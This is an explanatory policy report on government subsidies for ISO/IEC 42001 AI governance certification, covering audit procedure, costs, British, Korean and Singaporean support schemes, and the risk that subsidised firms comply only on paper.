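# Subsidising AI governance certification and the risk of symbolic compliance

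## AI governance certificates, subsidies and symbolic compliance

An artificial intelligence (AI) governance certificate is a statement by an independent auditing company that an organisation manages its AI systems as a published standard requires. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Some governments now pay part of a firm's certification costs, hoping that more firms will manage AI carefully and fewer people will be harmed. The risk is symbolic compliance, in which firms take the money and produce the documents but carry on much as before.

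### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like the older ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It specifies how an organisation must run its policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews, but sets no level of performance. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, so a company that trains its own models and a clinic that buys a diagnostic tool may hold the same certificate.

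India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) gives the requirements in full. Top management must write an AI policy and assign responsibility for the management system. The firm must set criteria for acceptable and unacceptable risks, assess its AI risks against them and decide how to treat the unacceptable ones. It must also carry out a separate impact assessment of how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies.

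The firm then chooses controls, which are specific measures to reduce a risk. An annex lists 38, including a channel for staff to report concerns, a record of where training data came from, and event logs while a system is in use. A firm need not adopt all 38. It writes a "statement of applicability" that names the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it includes and leaves out. After that it must audit itself at planned intervals, have top management review the results, and correct the causes of any problems.

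The standard sets no maximum error rate, required level of resistance to misuse, or test that a model has to pass. The firm chooses its own measures and thresholds. For example, the guidance attached to the standard mentions the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive results that are correct and the share of real cases it detects. If two firms choose this measure, one may set a target of 0.95 and the other 0.70, and both can conform. If a system misses the firm's own target, the guidance advises the firm to reconsider the intended use or the performance requirements, or to manage the deficiency. Management approves any remaining risk.

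*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, from the assessment procedures that show whether a given system meets a given requirement, such as the ISO/IEC method for evaluating the robustness of a neural network. A certificate for the management standard does not imply that anyone has run such a procedure. This limit is understandable, since a standard meant for clinics, banks and chatbot makers alike could hardly set one error rate for all of them. Good management routines may well lead to safer systems, but the certificate does not show whether they do.

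### From application to certificate

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies, mostly commercial companies, do that under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers all management system audits, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO added for AI in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces much of both standards in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

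The firm first defines the scope, which may be the whole company or one part of it. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, which stops a firm from leaving out the awkward steps around a system it wants certified. As worded, this requirement does not seem to oblige a firm to include every AI system it has, so a buyer needs to read the certificate's scope line before concluding anything about a particular product.

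Stage 1 of the audit is mainly a document review. The auditors study the design of the firm's management system, judge whether it is ready, and write a report. In stage 2 they visit the firm, though "on-site" work can include remote access to electronic sites. They check whether the system operates in practice by interviewing staff, watching processes and reading records. One stated aim is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". Auditors must also determine whether the system is effective and has achieved its objectives, but those objectives are the firm's own.

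Several features of the visit affect what it can detect. Auditors and client agree the dates in advance. The auditors see a sample of the evidence and must tell the client at the closing meeting that this introduces uncertainty. A client may declare source code or raw data too confidential to show, and the certification body then decides whether it can audit adequately without them. NABCB repeats a note from the general rulebook that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

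If the auditors find a major failure to meet a requirement, the firm must fix it and the certification body must verify the fix before the firm can be certified. For a minor failure, an acceptable plan to fix it is enough. Someone other than the auditors decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. Surveillance audits take place at least once a calendar year, with the first within twelve months of the certification decision, and a recertification audit takes place in the third year, before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits need not cover the full system. The certification body can also visit at short notice or unannounced, for instance after a complaint, but these visits are not part of the normal cycle.

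The certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Outsiders can ask the certification body whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. The audit report stays confidential unless the firm agrees to release it or the law requires disclosure.

Accreditation is official recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. A national accreditation body usually grants it after an assessment against the same two rulebooks. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* reports that Singapore opened its programme on 17 February 2025. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that Britain has completed a pilot and takes applications. Assessors look at auditors' experience, among other things. ISO asks for at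 least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated sits above the national bodies. It took over on 1 January 2026 from the two international organisations that had shared the work (BIPM, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*). Its members recognise one another's accreditations under a single arrangement, so a certificate accredited in one country has credibility in others (NATA, *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters*, 2026). These bodies oversee the certifier, which the firm selects and pays, but do not certify the firm themselves.

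### What a small firm pays

The available prices deserve some caution because they come from companies that sell audits, software or advice. The audit fee is best considered separately from the cost of preparing for the audit.

The audit fee depends on the number of auditor days, which depends on how many people at the firm work with AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives the day counts from ISO/IEC 42006. For one to ten such people, the audit takes 3.5 days if the firm only uses AI, 5 if it handles the whole life cycle from design to deployment, and 6.5 if it has several roles. ISMS Directory's *How Much Does ISO 27001 Certification Cost in 2026?* puts the average rate for information security audits at $1,500 a day. If AI auditors charge about the same, the fee would be $5,250 to $9,750.

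Vendors' own estimates start near there and go higher. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, estimates $7,000 to $20,000 for firms with up to 50 employees, and CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* gives $5,000 to $25,000 without limiting the figure to small firms. Part of the spread probably reflects real differences in the work required. NSAI, Ireland's national certifier, bases audit time on headcount, then adjusts it by a percentage for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties.

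Preparing for certification costs more than the audit. Elevate Consult estimates that implementation costs two to three times the audit fee. Its figures for small firms imply $14,000 to $60,000 for implementation, or $21,000 to $80,000 including the audit. CertPro estimates a total of $15,000 to $60,000 for small to mid-sized organisations. In Britain, ISMS.online estimates £4,000 to £22,500 for consultants alone. A reasonable range for a small firm's first certificate is therefore $15,000 to $80,000, of which the audit fee is perhaps a quarter to a third.

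After certification, firms also pay for annual surveillance audits, which Elevate Consult's *Is Managed ISO 42001 Compliance Support Worth Your Budget?* estimates cost 30 to 40 per cent of the original fee each. For a firm with up to 50 employees, the initial audit and two surveillance audits cost somewhere between $11,000 and $36,000 in total over a three-year cycle.

The split between the audit fee and preparation matters when designing a subsidy. Officials can check the fee on an invoice. Much of the preparation is staff time, which never appears on an invoice, but any change in a firm's practice happens during preparation. A firm that wants the certificate cheaply will spend less on preparation, since it has little control over the number of audit days.

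### The economic case for paying

Advocates of a subsidy can argue that certification is a greater burden for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, usually firms with fewer than 250 employees), because audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. On Sensiba's figures, a firm with ten people using AI needs 0.35 auditor days per person, while one with 175 needs about 0.05, not counting preparation such as writing policies. Taken alone, this is a weak argument for a subsidy. Many things cost small firms more per head, and a firm that exposes few people to its AI may be right not to seek certification.

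The argument for a subsidy is stronger when certification benefits people other than the firm. If a small lender's credit model wrongly rejects applicants, the applicants bear most of the loss, so the lender has too little reason to look for the fault. Suppose certification costs a firm *c*, brings it a private gain *b* in sales or avoided trouble, and brings everyone else a safety benefit *e*. The firm certifies without a subsidy if *b* is at least *c*, but society gains whenever *b* + *e* is greater than *c*. A subsidy is therefore useful when *b* < *c* < *b* + *e*, and it needs to be no larger than *c* − *b*. With a hypothetical cost of $40,000, private gain of $30,000 and benefit to others of $25,000, a $10,000 subsidy is enough to make the firm certify, which leaves society $15,000 better off.

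This calculation can go wrong in two ways. If *b* already exceeds *c*, the firm would have certified anyway and the payment changes nothing. And because *e* comes from what the firm does differently rather than from the certificate, it is close to zero for a firm that changes nothing, while the subsidy costs the same.

Another argument for subsidies is that buyers lack information. A company buying a recruitment tool cannot easily tell whether its maker tests for bias. Buyers who cannot tell which firms are careful will not pay extra for care, so careful firms lose business to cheaper, careless ones. A trustworthy certificate would help, and NSAI promotes certification as a signal to customers, regulators and partners. But where buyers do reward the certificate, as the Singapore Accreditation Council suggests when it mentions new business opportunities for SMEs, *b* rises and the need for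 public money falls. The argument is therefore strongest in the early years of a standard, when few buyers recognise it, and it holds only if careless firms find the certificate harder to get than careful ones do.

### Two firms with the same certificate

Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, each have 40 staff, sell software that ranks job applicants, and hold an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the same scope. Their risk registers contain the same entry: the software may rank older applicants below equally qualified younger ones.

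At Alder, engineers test every update for this effect against a limit set in the impact assessment. Last year they held back two releases because of the test. Customer complaints about odd rankings reach someone with the authority to switch the feature off. The company did none of this before it began work on the standard. Alder's implementation is substantive because it has changed the company's daily practice, as the standard is meant to do.

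Birch bought its documents from a consultant. Its engineers ran the age test once, shortly before stage 2, and have since shipped updates as they always did. A manager puts new dates on the risk register before each surveillance audit. This is symbolic compliance, in which a firm holds the certificate and the documents but its daily practice stays largely the same.

Birch is breaking its own procedures, and an auditor who asks for the test record of a particular update should find the gap. Whether that happens depends on the sample, how many days the auditor has, and how well Birch uses the notice it gets. Birch could carry on as it is with less risk by setting the limit so loosely that every update passes, running the test each time and filing the results. It would then be following its own policy. An auditor might question whether such a loose limit is sensible, but would have no outside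 number to compare it with. Longer or better audits can therefore catch neglected tests far more easily than undemanding ones. To prevent undemanding tests, someone other than the firm has to set the threshold.

Most real firms fall somewhere between these two, and may take one control seriously while neglecting another. Alder's diligence also does not prove that its software is fair, since its test could be poor.

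### From public money to safer AI

A subsidy depends on five steps to make anyone safer: money, uptake, practice, checking and outcome. The government pays when a firm meets some condition, such as presenting an invoice or a certificate. The payment has to bring in firms that would otherwise have stayed out, which economists call additionality. Those firms have to change what they do, and someone has to be able to tell which ones did. The false pass rate is the probability that a firm like Birch, which did not change, passes the check. Finally, the changed practice has to reduce harm, which is hard to establish unless someone other than the firm measures it by a method fixed beforehand.

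Losses at each link multiply. Suppose a ministry pays 100 firms $10,000 each. Fifty would have certified anyway, and 20 of the other 50 change their practice. The ministry has spent $1 million, or $50,000 for every firm that changed because of the subsidy, which is double the $25,000 benefit to others assumed above. Some of that money is a transfer to firms rather than a waste of resources, but a ministry comparing uses for its budget would still count it. The real proportions for AI certificates are largely unknown, because the standard dates only from the end of 2023. Most of the measured evidence comes from environmental management, workplace safety and cybersecurity, which have had certificates and public incentives for much longer.

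## What existing public schemes pay for

Every subsidy has a payment trigger, the event that releases the money. For AI governance, the trigger could be a place on a course, a paid invoice, a certificate, a test report, or a test score above a set threshold. The choice matters because the imaginary Birch can produce an invoice and a certificate as easily as Alder can, but would have more trouble scoring well on a test that someone else had designed.

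Public support for AI certification and testing is recent and mostly small. Britain has paid for learning, South Korean agencies pay for certificates and test reports, and Singapore helps firms get their applications tested.

### Free training and advice in Britain

BridgeAI is a programme of Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, for four sectors: agriculture and food processing, construction, transport, and the creative industries. BSI, the national standards body, offered small and medium-sized firms in those sectors free training on ISO/IEC 42001 through the programme. Innovate UK Business Connect's *AI Management Standards Training* describes five one-day online courses on basic terms, impact assessment, risk management, the standard's controls, and its requirements. BSI scheduled them in three training weeks from January 2025. Each course includes an exam, and someone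 who completes all five earns the title of AI Management Practitioner. This is a personal qualification and does not mean that anyone has audited the person's employer.

BridgeAI also offered up to three days of free consultancy (*Free help with AI standards for small businesses*, 2025). The offer was open to firms in the same sectors that wanted to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 or the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, provided BSI had not already certified them. They had to register by 30 June 2025. BSI's consultants would compare a firm's practice with the standard, recommend ways to close the gaps, and draw up a plan.

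Unlike some British grants for cybersecurity certificates, neither offer put money towards an audit fee. One advantage is that the help goes to preparation, where a firm's practice can change. A manager who only wants a certificate for the website has little reason to attend five days of courses. Excluding firms that BSI had already certified also avoids some spending on work already done, although firms certified by another body could apparently still apply.

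The weakness is that a firm can take the three days of advice and change nothing. BridgeAI's published terms include no later visit to check whether the firm has carried out the plan, and a firm that did so would have to pay for the implementation and the audit with its own money. BSI, which also sells certification, may gain customers whether or not firms act on the advice.

China also offers help in kind, though alongside an obligation. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that the country's interim measures on AI ethics combine formal reviews with service centres and standardised assessment tools that help firms identify their risks. It describes ethics under these rules as a capability that firms can outsource. This could help a small firm without specialists, or merely supply it with finished paperwork, depending on how much of the work its own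 engineers do.

### Korean grants for certificates and test reports

Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). According to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (Vietnam's Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, 2025), the science minister may support voluntary verification and certification by issuing guidelines and by backing research, equipment and the training of specialists. The minister may also give small and medium-sized firms information, administrative help and money to take part.

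Article 30 permits payment but does not require it. It leaves the terms of support for small firms to a presidential decree, and the summary gives no amount or trigger for payment. Actual sums are found only in the terms of individual agencies, and two city agencies published detailed terms in spring 2026.

#### Bucheon

The industry promotion agency of Bucheon, a city west of Seoul, called for applications to a small programme that helps firms bring AI products to market (부천산업진흥원, *2026 부천시 인공지능(AI) 사업화 지원사업*, 2026). Applicants must be small or medium-sized firms that have their headquarters in the city and develop AI products or services. The budget of 35 million won (about $24,000 at the 2025 exchange rate of roughly 1,450 won to the dollar) pays for five awards for testing and certification and ten for marketing.

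A testing or certification award covers 80 per cent of the cost, up to 3 million won (about $2,100). Consultancy for the test or certificate also qualifies. The firm pays first, between May and October. In November it shows the agency the result, and the agency reimburses the firm.

The agency accepts a wide range of evidence. Its examples of AI certificates include the Korean Standards Association's "AI+" mark and the Telecommunications Technology Association's CAT certificate, and it also accepts the latter association's verification test. It does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but it will consider other certificates that it recognises as AI-related. It also accepts certificates for general software quality and carbon neutrality, so a firm could satisfy an AI scheme with a document unrelated to how its AI behaves.

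The cap matters more than the 80 per cent rate because a firm reaches it once its costs pass 3.75 million won, or about $2,600. The lowest estimate given earlier for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit was $5,250. If Korean auditors charge similar fees, the grant would cover at most 40 per cent of the audit fee, and between 3 and 14 per cent of the full $15,000 to $80,000 cost of a first certificate. This is probably too little to persuade a firm that was not already close to certifying. The timetable also favours firms that were already close, since a firm selected in May must have its certificate by 31 October.

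An outside committee scores applications for certification on technical fit, the need for the certificate, its link to commercialisation, feasibility and the firm's capability, but not on the risk that the product poses to the public. A firm that moves its headquarters out of Bucheon during the project must return all the money, and one that leaves within a year afterwards may have to return half. The agency can also recover money after false statements or duplicate funding, but the rules contain no penalty for letting the certificate lapse. The city is paying for local business growth, a reasonable aim for an industry agency, rather than for safety.

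#### Pyeongtaek

A larger grant comes from the industry promotion agency of Pyeongtaek, a manufacturing city south of Seoul. 평택산업진흥원's *2026년도 「시험 인증 지원사업」 기업 모집 공고* (2026) is a call for about seven firms to share up to 70 million won for testing and certification of any kind. Each firm can receive 80 per cent of its fees, up to 10 million won (about $6,900). The grant would cover 71 to 80 per cent of a small firm's AI audit fee on the estimates used above, but the call does not mention the consultancy that often precedes an audit.

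It is less clear whether an AI certificate qualifies. The agency's list includes management system standards such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment, but not ISO/IEC 42001. The agency considers unlisted certificates case by case, provided that a recognised body issues them and the firm can document the fee. Applicants must also be local firms whose main business is manufacturing. A maker of inspection cameras that use AI might therefore get an ISO/IEC 42001 audit paid for, but a company that only writes AI software could not apply.

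The agency pays the grant in two halves. To receive the first, a firm must sign an agreement, deposit its own 20 per cent in a dedicated account, and take out insurance that guarantees the whole grant. It receives the second after finishing the work and submitting a report with invoices and proof of the result. Only certificates obtained and test reports issued count, so the first half is an advance that the agency can recover. This suits a firm short of cash better than Bucheon's arrangement, which leaves the firm carrying the entire cost for months.

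A panel of three to five outside experts marks the project out of 100 before the second half of the subsidy is released, and the pass mark is 70. Obtaining the certificate or report earns up to 20 points. Another 30 are for the objectivity and reliability of the document and its fit with industrial policy, 30 for proper spending and complete paperwork, and 20 for wider effects such as sales and jobs. The panel works from documents, and a firm like Birch is good at producing a complete file. None of the criteria covers whether the firm changed its daily practice.

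The penalties are stricter than Bucheon's. A firm that fails through very poor work must repay the full grant and is banned from the agency's schemes for three years, and a firm that submits false results is banned for five. Firms must also answer surveys about performance and satisfaction for three years after the project. An ISO/IEC 42001 certification cycle also lasts three years, so an agency with this arrangement could easily use the surveys to ask whether a firm had kept its certificate and passed its surveillance audits, though the published terms do not mention any plan to do so.

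Both cities pay for a certificate only once it has been granted, but for a test they require only a report. Neither agency sets a minimum score, so a firm whose product does badly can still recover the cost of the test. This is sensible if the aim is to encourage testing, since a firm that fears a bad result would otherwise have a reason not to test.

#### Cheaper audits and loan guarantees

The one Korean arrangement that names ISO/IEC 42001 offers firms lower fees rather than a grant. The Asia Business Daily's *Kibo-Korea Standard Association Join Hands to Foster AI Sector* reports that the Korea Technology Finance Corporation (Kibo), a public institution that guarantees loans to technology firms, has signed an agreement with the Korean Standards Association. Kibo is to find promising small firms that are commercialising AI, recommend them to the association, and lower their guarantee fees.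 The association is to audit those firms against ISO/IEC 42001 and reduce its audit fees.

The announcement doesn't state any amounts or whether a firm keeps the cheaper guarantee if it fails the audit or never finishes it. Kibo selects firms for commercial promise, so the closest thing to a trigger for the benefit is a recommendation from a lender's guarantor. The arrangement could still be worth more than either city's grant. For example, on a guarantee of 1 billion won, a fee cut of half a percentage point would save a firm 5 million won a year, which is more than Bucheon's maximum.

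### Singapore's support for technical tests

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox matches organisations that build or use generative AI applications with companies that specialise in testing those applications. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the sandbox on 7 July 2025 as a permanent successor to a pilot that began in February 2025.

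#### What the pilot did and found

The pilot paired 17 organisations with 16 testing companies from Singapore and eight other places, as the AI Verify Foundation reports in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The generative AI applications tested came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and their tasks included summarising documents, extracting data, answering questions and writing code. Twelve served staff and five served outside users. In 12 of the 17, a person stayed involved in the work.

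The AI Verify Foundation set ground rules that excluded much of what a management system audit covers. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, which ruled out mere prototypes. The testers had to examine the whole application, not only the underlying language model. They had to run technical tests instead of checking compliance with processes, and be independent of the organisation that built or used the application.

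The participants found it hard to decide what to test. Most wanted to assess accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and harmful content. Ready-made benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were little help except for checking harmful content in applications open to the public. Testers mostly built new test data for each application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual situations. They relied mainly on human reviewers and other language models to grade the answers. The foundation concluded that human review alone would be too slow at scale, but that people must calibrate the grading models. It also advised testers to examine intermediate steps inside an application, since the final output may not show where a fault arose.

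Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, one of the testing companies, told the AI Verify Foundation that running tests and computing numbers was easy, but choosing the tests and interpreting the results was hard. This matters if firms are to be paid by test score. If each application needs its own test data and its own threshold for a good result, two scores are not comparable, and a firm that helps to choose the threshold can choose an easy one.

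The pilot was meant to record emerging practice in testing, and its main findings give little information on how many applications had serious faults or how many became safer. Data from 17 volunteers could not have given reliable rates of either for the wider economy. The pilot does show that outside companies can test working applications in hospitals and banks, which a management certificate does not require.

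#### What the sandbox pays for

The sandbox keeps most of the pilot's rules. According to IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), an applicant's system must use a large language model or a similar model, with an exception for some older image, video and voice systems. The test must also teach the organisers something new about testing. The programme is partly a way of buying knowledge, so a second bank with a similar chatbot might not qualify.

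The funding terms are vague. At launch the organisers were "working towards partial funding" of testers' fees, to be paid to the organisation whose application is tested. One criterion would be that the test is carried out in Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation also advertises "limited funding" for access to specialists, but states no rate, cap or list of documents that a firm must submit. Applicants and testers negotiate the price between themselves. If the funding works as planned, a completed and billed test will trigger payment.

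A test may take up to three months and ends in a published case study, in which participants describe the application, the risks they considered, the methods and thresholds they used, and the difficulties they met. They do not have to publish the results, which go to IMDA or another regulator only if the participant asks and the regulator agrees. Participants do not receive a certificate or regulatory approval. The OECD's policy navigator entry, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), described the programme as still running in May 2026. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that Singapore also announced a scheme that month to accredit the testing companies.

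Confidentiality gives an organisation less to fear from a bad result, so it is more likely to bring an application that worries it and to let the testers examine it thoroughly. But the public body paying part of the bill cannot tell whether the tests found any problems or whether the firm then fixed them. Symbolic compliance is less attractive here than with a certificate, because a firm gets only a case study to show customers. A firm could still choose a safe application, have it tested on easy questions and use the case study for publicity.

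### Rewards that involve no payment

A government can also make a certificate more valuable to a firm without giving the firm cash. Korea does this through public purchasing. Under Article 30 of its AI Framework Act, state agencies that use "high-impact" AI must give priority consideration to products that have gone through verification or certification, according to the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal. Providers of such AI must also try to get it verified or certified before they offer it. High-impact AI is AI that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists medical devices, hiring and loan assessments among them.

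Article 35 adds a similar reward for firms that assess how their high-impact AI affects fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, calls this use of public purchasing relatively novel. The product must have undergone an assessment but, as described, the firm qualifies however many problems the assessment found. A buyer who reads the assessment may still react to its contents.

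Such priority can easily be worth more than the cash grants. If a public contract would bring a firm a profit of $50,000, and priority raises its chance of winning from 20 to 30 per cent, the expected gain is $5,000. That is more than twice Bucheon's maximum grant, and it recurs with each contract. Certification budgets don't include the cost of this priority, which falls on rival bidders and, if the certified product is worse, on the agency that buys it.

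Later changes may reduce the reward for verification. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's note on a draft decree of May 2026, explains that public buyers are to give priority to AI products in general from July 2026. To qualify, a supplier could have an industry association confirm that its product uses AI. The same amendments allow public money for people who have difficulty using AI services, such as older people and jobseekers. Neither measure depends on safety. If almost any AI product can obtain some priority, verification probably gives a supplier less of an advantage, though much depends on how buyers weigh verification against the general priority for AI products.

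Legal protection is another implicit subsidy. A legislature can give firms that follow a recognised framework a defence against a penalty or a lawsuit. A firm that expects a 5 per cent chance of a $200,000 penalty would value complete protection at about $10,000. If the penalty were instead Korea's maximum administrative fine under the Act, 30 million won or about $21,000, protection would be worth about $1,000. Protection is therefore worth most where penalties are high and the authorities enforce them.

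This kind of reward has two drawbacks that a grant lacks. It is worth most to firms that expect to cause harm, since careful firms need a defence less. And if it blocks private claims, the people harmed by the AI bear the loss. Both problems are worse when a firm can earn the defence with documents alone. The Korean Act avoids some of this with a narrower rule, under which a firm that has already implemented equivalent measures under another law counts as having met its duties for high-impact AI. Because the measures must be in place, a certificate alone would not obviously satisfy the rule.

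### The schemes by trigger

The table leaves out purchasing priority and legal protection because no agency pays a bill for either. The Kibo agreement appears under invoices because it lowers the bill, though its exact conditions are unknown.

| Trigger | Scheme | Who may apply | Support | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or advice | BridgeAI courses, UK | SMEs in four sectors | Up to five free one-day courses | Eligibility |
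| Training or advice | BridgeAI consultancy, UK | SMEs in the same sectors that want to adopt either standard | Up to three free days | Eligibility |
| Invoice | Kibo agreement, Korea | AI firms that Kibo recommends | Lower audit and guarantee fees, amounts not stated | Kibo's recommendation |
| Certificate | Bucheon, Korea | Local SMEs that develop AI | 80% of costs, up to 3 million won | Payment by the firm and a certificate |
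| Certificate | Pyeongtaek, Korea | Local manufacturing SMEs; AI certificates case by case | 80% of fees, up to 10 million won, half in advance | Certificate, invoices and a pass from the panel |
| Test performed | Bucheon and Pyeongtaek | As above | As above | Test report, with no minimum score stated |
| Test performed | Global AI Assurance Sandbox, Singapore | Builders and users of generative AI applications | Partial funding planned, amount not stated | Not stated |
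| Test passed | None found | – | – | – |

None of these schemes pays for a safety result. Bucheon may come closest, by accident, because a firm that chooses a product certificate with a demanding AI test gets the grant only if its AI passes. But the firm could get the same grant for a carbon certificate instead. Singapore supports the most relevant kind of evidence, but the results stay with the firm and its tester. Other governments may set different conditions for payment, and the obvious places to look are Chinese cities, the EU's subsidised testing facilities and American state laws.

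## How a subsidy changes which firms seek a certificate

A subsidy affects AI safety only through the firms that respond to it. Buyers have more reason to trust the certificate if the subsidy attracts careful firms that the audit fee had kept out, and less reason if it mostly attracts firms like Birch.

### The decision to certify

With a subsidy of *s*, a firm certifies if *b* + *s* exceeds *c*, where *b* is again its private gain and *c* is the cost of the audit and preparation. The subsidy therefore changes the decision only for firms whose gain falls short of the cost by less than *s*.

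The gain from certification varies widely between firms. According to Berliner and Prakash's *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2013), General Motors, Ford and BMW require their overseas suppliers to be certified to the environmental standard ISO 14001. For those suppliers the certificate is worth as much as the contract, so subsidising the fee makes no difference to whether they seek one.

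Berliner and Prakash studied 129 countries from 1997 to 2009. They found that exports to, and investment from, countries where ISO 14001 was popular led more firms to certify, but only in countries with poor regulation, which they measured by corruption. They argue that foreign buyers tend to judge a firm by its country's reputation, so a clean firm in a badly governed country has more need to stand out. The data are by country, so they do not show whether the firms that certified were the clean ones. But the findings suggest that a certificate is worth most where buyers know little else about a firm, which is probably true of AI as well.

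Where buyers don't care about a certificate, a subsidy has to cover nearly the whole cost, including at each renewal. Abate, Bernard and colleagues point out in *Buyers’ response to third-party quality certification* that attempts to introduce independent quality certification in the farm markets of low-income countries have often failed.

### When buyers can learn from a certificate

Economists call a certificate a signal if buyers can infer something about a firm from its choice to get one. This works when careful firms find the certificate worth its cost and careless firms do not.

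Suppose the audit fee is £12,000. A careful firm already tests its models and would need to spend £8,000 documenting its procedures. A careless firm would have to spend £20,000 building those procedures before it could pass. The certificate therefore costs the first firm £20,000 in total and the second £32,000. If it brings either firm £25,000 in extra business, only the careful firm certifies, and buyers can use the certificate to identify it. A subsidy of £9,000 lowers the two costs to £11,000 and £23,000. Both firms now certify, so buyers can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

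The same subsidy can also have the opposite effect. If the certificate is worth only £15,000, neither firm certifies without help, and a £9,000 subsidy leads only the careful firm to certify, as would any amount between £5,000 and £17,000. So whether a subsidy creates or destroys a signal depends on the certificate's market value, which a ministry can only estimate. That value also falls when buyers notice that careless firms are getting certified.

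Both versions assume that the audit forces the careless firm to do the work. If Birch can pass by buying a set of documents for £5,000, its certificate costs less than Alder's, and no fee or subsidy can attract Alder without also attracting Birch.

### What an additional certificate costs

The following numbers are illustrative. A ministry pays 75 per cent of a £12,000 fee, or £9,000 per firm, and 1,000 firms certify with its help. Of these, 400 would have certified anyway, so the ministry has spent £9 million on 600 additional certificates, or £15,000 each. If 30 per cent of the 600 additional firms change their practice, the ministry has paid £50,000 for each one that does so.

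Suppose also that 80 per cent of the original 400 were careful firms.

| | Certified firms | Careful firms | Careful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have certified anyway | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Newcomers | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| All certified firms | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The number of careful firms has gone up by 180, while the careful share of certified firms has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent. A ministry that cares mainly about practice might accept that. A hospital choosing between certified suppliers is worse off, since a certified firm is now as likely to be careless as careful. The certificate still helps the hospital if fewer than half of uncertified firms are careful, but if more than half are, the hospital would do better to choose an uncertified firm.

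A smaller subsidy would have a lower additionality rate but could still be better value. If the number of newcomers is proportional to the subsidy, £3,000 would bring in 200 of them. A third of the certificates would be additional, compared with 60 per cent under the larger subsidy. Yet each additional certificate would cost the ministry £9,000 instead of £15,000, because it would pay much less to the 400 firms that needed no subsidy. Real firms may not respond proportionally, however, and a small payment may bring in almost nobody.

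### Adverse selection in privacy seals

Adverse selection occurs when an offer appeals most to the people or firms that the offerer least wants, as when bad drivers buy the most insurance. The best-known measurement of it in certification comes from online privacy seals, which websites display to reassure visitors. TRUSTe, an American organisation, sold the leading seal and relied largely on applicants' own accounts of how they used personal data.

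*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular on the web. It measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded each program a site offered, installed it on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware.

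Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) failed tests of trustworthiness, compared with 2.5 per cent of about 528,000 sites without it. Sites with complicated features have more ways to fail such tests and may also be more likely to want a seal, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The seal's association with untrustworthiness was weaker among these sites but still statistically significant.

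The membership also got worse over time. None of the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, while 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006 did. (This is presumably lower than the 5.4 per cent figure because it covers TRUSTe's whole list and not only popular sites.) Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and assumed that bad sites had always been bad. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could exploit until users noticed. The same could happen to AI certificates if the first holders are unusually diligent and a subsidy then attracts many more firms.

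A competing seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, had stricter entry rules, including membership of a local bureau and a satisfactory complaints record. Only 3 of its 287 sites failed. The top annual fees were similar, at $7,000 for BBBOnLine and $7,999 for TRUSTe, so price is unlikely to explain the difference. However, three failures are too few to support a firm conclusion.

 

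The gap between BBBOnLine's sites and others was not statistically significant, and the estimate was reversed among sites with downloads or forms. BBBOnLine also had long delays and issued only 631 certificates before it closed the seal to new applicants, so its stricter checks may have been hard to provide on a large scale.

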